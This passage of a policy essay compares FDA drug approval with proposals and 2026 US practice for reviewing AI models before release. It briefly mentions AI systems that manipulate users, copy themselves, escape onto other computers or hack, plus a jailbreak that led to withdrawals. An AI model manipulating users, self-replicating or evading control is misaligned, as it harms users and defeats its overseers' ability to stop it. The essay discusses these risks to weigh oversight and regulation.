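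Guerreiro and colleagues also consider algorithms that manipulate users into acting against their own interests, which is closer to the op-ed's concern. In that version, the developer suffers none of the harm. Without regulation, it always releases the algorithm to everyone immediately and never withdraws it.

### Delay, capture and free speech

People can die because approval delays good products. The usual example is beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. European doctors could prescribe several of them years before American doctors could, and critics of the FDA blame the wait for thousands of deaths. Officials have a reason to be too slow, because the public can identify the victims of a bad drug more easily than the people a delayed drug would have saved.

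How much this matters depends on the product. People waiting for a new feed algorithm still have the old one, but delaying a model that helped doctors diagnose cancer would be more like delaying a beta-blocker. It also depends on how bad the harm could be. In the example at the start of this section, approval prevents so much harm that it beats untested release even if the delay destroys the product's entire benefit. If the possible loss were 500 instead of 1,500, a delay that wiped out 40% of the benefit would make untested release the better policy.

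The AI Now Institute argues that review before sale also produces knowledge that would not otherwise exist. Companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until the FDA required evidence. Review puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, whereas enforcement after release often begins with a journalist or a whistleblower. Review can also establish whether a product has any benefit, which red-teaming does not try to do. These are strong arguments for compulsory testing, but the institute does not endorse a new agency. Many of the experts it consulted answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked whether AI needs an FDA. The institute concludes that this kind of review suits particular applications better than general-purpose models, whose possible uses nobody can list in advance.

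*Certified Safe* proposes a way to review even general-purpose models. The scheme is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. The regulator would work with the developer from the beginning, which could reduce the delay at the end. The scheme would cover any model that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

Before training, the developer would have to describe the model, predict its abilities at several stages, and show that its data centres could resist theft. A developer that overestimated the model's abilities would pay for unnecessary safeguards, and one that underestimated them could have its training halted. During training, the regulator would write a list of safety requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the results were satisfactory, the regulator would issue a card stating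 how the developer could deploy the model and what monitoring it had to do.

The hard part is writing the list of requirements. Engineers have learned over a century what makes aircraft crash, but nobody has a comparable list for AI, and *Certified Safe* names this as one of the scheme's main challenges. Another is that a developer could secretly use an unapproved model inside the company. The scheme's case for copying the FAA rests partly on the safety record of American commercial aviation. That record excludes two foreign crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 after the FAA had certified the plane.

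Regulators may also end up serving the companies they regulate, a problem known as capture. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports on how it spends them. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. An AI regulator would have an extra conflict of interest, because it would probably have to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose products it would be reviewing.

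Big companies can also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. A high computing threshold like the one in *Certified Safe* would spare most small firms, though not a new company trying to compete at the frontier. Taxpayer funding would remove the problem with fees, but the agency would still need experts, and many of them would come from the industry. An industry with only a few large firms is easier to supervise but has more power to influence the agency.

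The First Amendment may be the most serious obstacle to a US agency that regulates social media feeds. Courts could treat choosing and ordering posts as an editorial activity, like a newspaper's choice of stories, and the amendment limits the government's power to interfere with that. In 2024 the Supreme Court considered the question in a challenge to a Texas law on how platforms moderate content, and sent the case back to lower courts. The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, which are close to the kind that worried Groth, Nitzberg and Russell.

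A duty to run trials and publish the results would probably be easier to defend in court than a veto. The AI Now Institute describes an argument that courts should be lenient towards laws that only require platforms to disclose facts about their services. Publication might embarrass a company into changing a harmful feed, but it would not stop a company willing to put up with the embarrassment.

### The FDA's own attempt to adapt

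The FDA already reviews medical devices that contain AI, and it faces several of these problems itself. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 such devices, but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for advice on how to regulate generative AI devices. The paper does not change policy or settle whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

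These devices have too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to test every one. The FDA is therefore considering competence tests inspired by the way doctors qualify, with exams, supervised practice and regular re-evaluation. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that a device would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device on real patients' past data or in the background without affecting care. Lenz objects that the FDA's paper does not explain how to set a pass mark for a device that gives varying answers and may keep changing.

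The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would reduce delay, but it would rely on the agency's powers after approval, when they are weakest, and the 26 fulfilled commitments out of 85 are a bad precedent. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this kind of exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to carry it out.

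Many of the new devices will depend on a general-purpose model from another company, which may not want to tell the device's manufacturer how the model works. The FDA has suggested that the model's developer could give the agency a confidential file about it, which manufacturers could refer to in their applications with the developer's permission. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers would still have to evaluate the finished device, and the FDA wants to know how they could detect and respond to updates to the underlying model. The files would be voluntary, and if a developer declined to provide one, the manufacturer would have to show that the device is safe without knowing much about its most important part.

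## From feed algorithms to frontier models: testing and licensing since 2023

In 2019, feed algorithms seemed to be the products that needed an FDA-style regulator. By 2023, senators were more worried about ChatGPT and other general-purpose models, and some of the people building those models were asking for regulation.

### The Senate hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke the agency's safety standards. Altman wanted the standards to focus on dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or escape onto other computers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur who testified with him, called for "a safety review like we use with the FDA" before any company widely deployed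 a system like ChatGPT. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred rules for specific high-stakes uses of AI, such as hiring and medicine.

Within days, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that politicians would struggle to agree on how much misinformation or bigotry justified keeping a chatbot off the market, and that licensing could protect Google and OpenAI from start-ups. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, expected courts to reject any law that required a licence to generate political speech. The article recommended funding research and waiting a year or two before passing a major law.

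The first two objections matter most for speech. They are weaker against Altman's proposal, because hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should be allowed to hack into a power station, and testers can check whether it is able to. Because the United States waited, it still had no agency with legal authority to review models when they became good at hacking three years later.

### What Russell asked for

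Russell testified at a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023 with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. He supported third-party testing, licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell proposed regulating AI on the same basic principle as medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Providers would have to show that their systems meet specified safety criteria before deploying or selling them. If a provider could not show this, and so could not release its system, Russell's answer was "so be it". The government would license providers and register their software, their hardware and possibly their large training runs. Russell thought the paperwork could be bearable,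 since an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open and around 50,000 new ones open every year.

Russell admitted that nobody could write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival, so he proposed banning specific behaviours. Providers would have to withdraw a system from the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists build biological weapons or defamed real people. They would also need a working off switch, which they would have to use if a system started replicating. Russell presented these rules as a minimum and said that a system could comply with all of them and still do harm.

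Russell put the most stress on forced recall. He proposed that a company whose system broke a rule should have to withdraw the system until it could show that the system would never do so again. He told the senators that AI start-ups were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, which no government agency could match. A company that might go out of business after a recall would have a reason to spend some of that money on understanding its systems. The FDA rarely withdraws a drug, so Russell was asking regulators to use this power much more actively than they do under the drug model.

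A trial also cannot show that a model will "never" break a rule. If a model gives *n* randomly chosen answers without breaking the rule, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it breaks the rule less than about 3/*n* of the time. Tutt's figure of 265 million accident-free miles comes from the same arithmetic. A million clean answers would therefore be compatible with three violations per million. At that rate, a model that answered a billion questions a day could break the rule 3,000 times a day, and more often if users were trying to make it misbehave.

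Russell proposed relying on mathematical guarantees rather than tests. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told another Senate forum that December that developers should prove that their systems would not cross certain "red lines", including defamation. He also believed that nobody understood how large language models work inside, so their developers could not have supplied such proofs. He had testified in July that ChatGPT had falsely accused an Australian mayor of bribery and an American law professor of sexual harassment, and his rule, taken literally, would have removed ChatGPT from the market.

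His own example of nuclear power suggests a more workable standard. He recalled that designers once had to show that a reactor would have no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, and that the requirement had since tightened to one in 10 million years. Regulators can tighten this kind of limit on how often something goes wrong as engineers learn more. A regulator could set similar limits for AI, with stricter ones for weapons advice than for defamation.

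Amodei likewise wanted models to pass safety tests before the public could use them "at all", with outsiders and government security experts doing some of the testing. He was more worried than Russell about whether the tests would work. He said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, and that a regulator that could not measure the danger would become "a rubber stamp". He urged Congress to have something in place by 2025 or 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wanted an agency but expected industry to try to capture it, so he also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies.

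Russell's testimony covered much of what CHAI's notice of the op-ed had left out, including who would have to prove what and what would happen to a company that failed. But it no longer included digital clinical trials. Testers can ask a chatbot how to make a pathogen and see whether it explains, without recruiting thousands of people or a control group.

Russell argued to the senators that feeds manipulate users into becoming more predictable, citing theory and simulations he had worked on with Carroll and colleagues. He blamed the platforms' secrecy for the lack of large experiments. He said one platform had negotiated with his team for three years and then backed out, and an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development said about ten people had told him the same story. Meta had by then run its 2020 election trials with outside academics, but it did so voluntarily,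 and another platform could refuse.

For feeds, he proposed giving researchers a legal right to use the platforms' systems and data. This was a smaller request than the op-ed's, because it would let outsiders study a feed without delaying its release. He proposed the same for chatbots, which he feared could shift the opinions of hundreds of millions of users. He did not list manipulation among the behaviours that would trigger a recall.

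### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

Congress did not create the agency. The leading AI companies instead made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden and agreed to share information with a small new testing unit in the Commerce Department. Under President Trump, this unit became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The drug analogy returned in the spring of 2026, inside an administration that had mostly opposed regulating AI. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company initially gave it only to selected organisations, to look for weaknesses in software. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The next day Kevin Hassett, the director of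 the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an executive order on AI. Under it, developers would release risky models only after the models had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

The White House soon retreated. Görgen (2026) writes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down Hassett's comments within the administration. The draft order that followed asked companies to volunteer their most capable models for government testing 90 days before launch. One clause said the order could not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

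Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. That morning David Sacks, who had been his AI adviser until March, warned him that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, also spoke to the president. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, with some invited executives already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including Steve Bannon, had just asked him for mandatory testing.

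Trump signed a scaled-back version of the executive order on 2 June. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that it asks some developers to give the government 30 days to review a model before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, uses classified tests to decide which models the policy covers.

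A 30-day review is more manageable than a 90-day one. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who noticed that six models came out in one three-month period. At that rate, the government would be examining about six models at any time under a 90-day review and about two under a 30-day review. Even two may be a lot for CAISI, which gets $10 million a year.

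### A veto through export controls

According to an October 2026 analysis published by the legal site Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, Fable and Mythos, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everybody. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model, reportedly at the White House's request.

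The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that people outside the government could learn little about the decision. Another private company had raised concerns about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with officials, who had assured the company that it was safe. The government justified the controls with verbal evidence, and nobody reported an expert evaluation. The public learned of this from journalists. After private talks, Fable came back with new safeguards that limited what it could do, but the government did not explain why these were enough.

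Cato calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than a formal one. It also opposes drug-style approval for AI, which it thinks invites regulatory capture and political favouritism. But it argues that an agency like the FDA would at least have powers defined by Congress, and would have to make decisions on technical grounds, publish its reasons and let companies appeal. Under the present arrangement, Cato argues, the White House can punish any AI company it dislikes, and companies that refuse the voluntary tests should expect retaliation.

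The due process argument is persuasive, but the prediction of retaliation is weaker because, by Cato's own account, Anthropic had cooperated with the testers. Anthropic's case suggests that cooperation offers little protection, which may be worse for the system because it gives companies less reason to volunteer. Cato also judges the process rather than the result. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed, stopping the models for 19 days may have been the right decision, but nobody outside the government has enough evidence to tell.

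The administration denies that it has built an FDA for AI. On the day of the signing, Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). This overstates the clause, which provides that nothing in the order "shall be construed to authorize" compulsory licensing, as quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority for compulsory licensing, but they keep their other powers, including the export controls they used ten days later.

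Sacks is right that no law requires a developer to get approval. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a government without a settled process would improvise when a dangerous model appeared. They hoped an order like the one Trump had just shelved would prevent this, but the June order did not.

### How the new system compares with drug approval

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for the voluntary reviews, and its staff went over the framework with the industry the next day. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish it, and only the participating companies would see the details. Enough is known about the system to compare it with drug approval.

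Testing is voluntary for AI developers, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug without completing its trials. A developer that declines a review breaks no law, but it risks officials using some other power against it, and it cannot know in advance which tests would satisfy them.

The standards are also secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents and obtained 132 pages in September. Marcus received the pages and shared them with his readers. He subtitled his account, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), "Very partly". In November the administration refused to hand over key documents despite having reached an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

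Keeping some of this material secret makes sense, because attackers could learn from a detailed hacking test and developers could train their models to do well on published questions. But the government could withhold the questions and still publish the pass mark, the procedure and the name of whoever makes the decision. Secrecy also favours big companies, because a small developer cannot design a model to meet a standard that only its larger competitors have read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

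The order does not require a formal approval at the end of the review, whereas the FDA gives a drug company a decision it can challenge in court. An AI developer may release its model after 30 days, but as Anthropic discovered, an earlier assurance from officials may offer little protection. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, and Cato sees no mechanism for another company to contest such a decision.

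The testers have also lost much of their independence. CAISI used to publish reports on models' capabilities but stopped, and in August Congress began to ask why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the unit's director lost the job within days of starting in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. The unit's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

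In October the administration was planning to make three of the unit's senior officials report to two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and cybersecurity director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, responded that nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts should make policy on such powerful technology. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others think the unit might get more money and attention closer to the president.

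The FDA is also part of the executive branch, and politicians put pressure on it. It is better protected because Congress created it by law and because outsiders can read its evaluations and may notice when its decision does not match the evidence. Görgen makes a related point about the NSA, whose evaluations are classified. The agency's job is to protect the United States rather than AI users around the world. It also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to use the same abilities it is supposed to check for danger.

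| Element | Drug approval | US review of frontier models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Yes, in phases set by the FDA | No, companies volunteer |
| Public standards | Yes | No, classified |
| Formal decision | Approval or a letter of response | None under the order |
| Reasons | The FDA's evaluations are public | None published for the June withdrawals |
| Appeal | Courts | Private negotiation in Anthropic's case |
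| Independence | An agency created by Congress | Testers reporting informally to the White House |

The government can therefore stop a model it has not tested, and its tests do not come with any clear power to stop a model. Separating the two loses most of the benefit of combining them. A drug company that fails a trial learns what went wrong, and so do its competitors if the evidence is public. Other AI developers learned little from Anthropic's withdrawal about what they should fix.

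The review also covers security risks such as hacking, a different danger from the one in the op-ed. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* notes that, judging by leaks to the press, the review leaves out many of the main concerns about AI safety. There is no sign that it examines how a model affects its users' opinions, and 30 days would be too short for most trials like those researchers have run on feeds. The review does not cover feed algorithms, so a social media company can still change what its American users see without any federal agency's approval.
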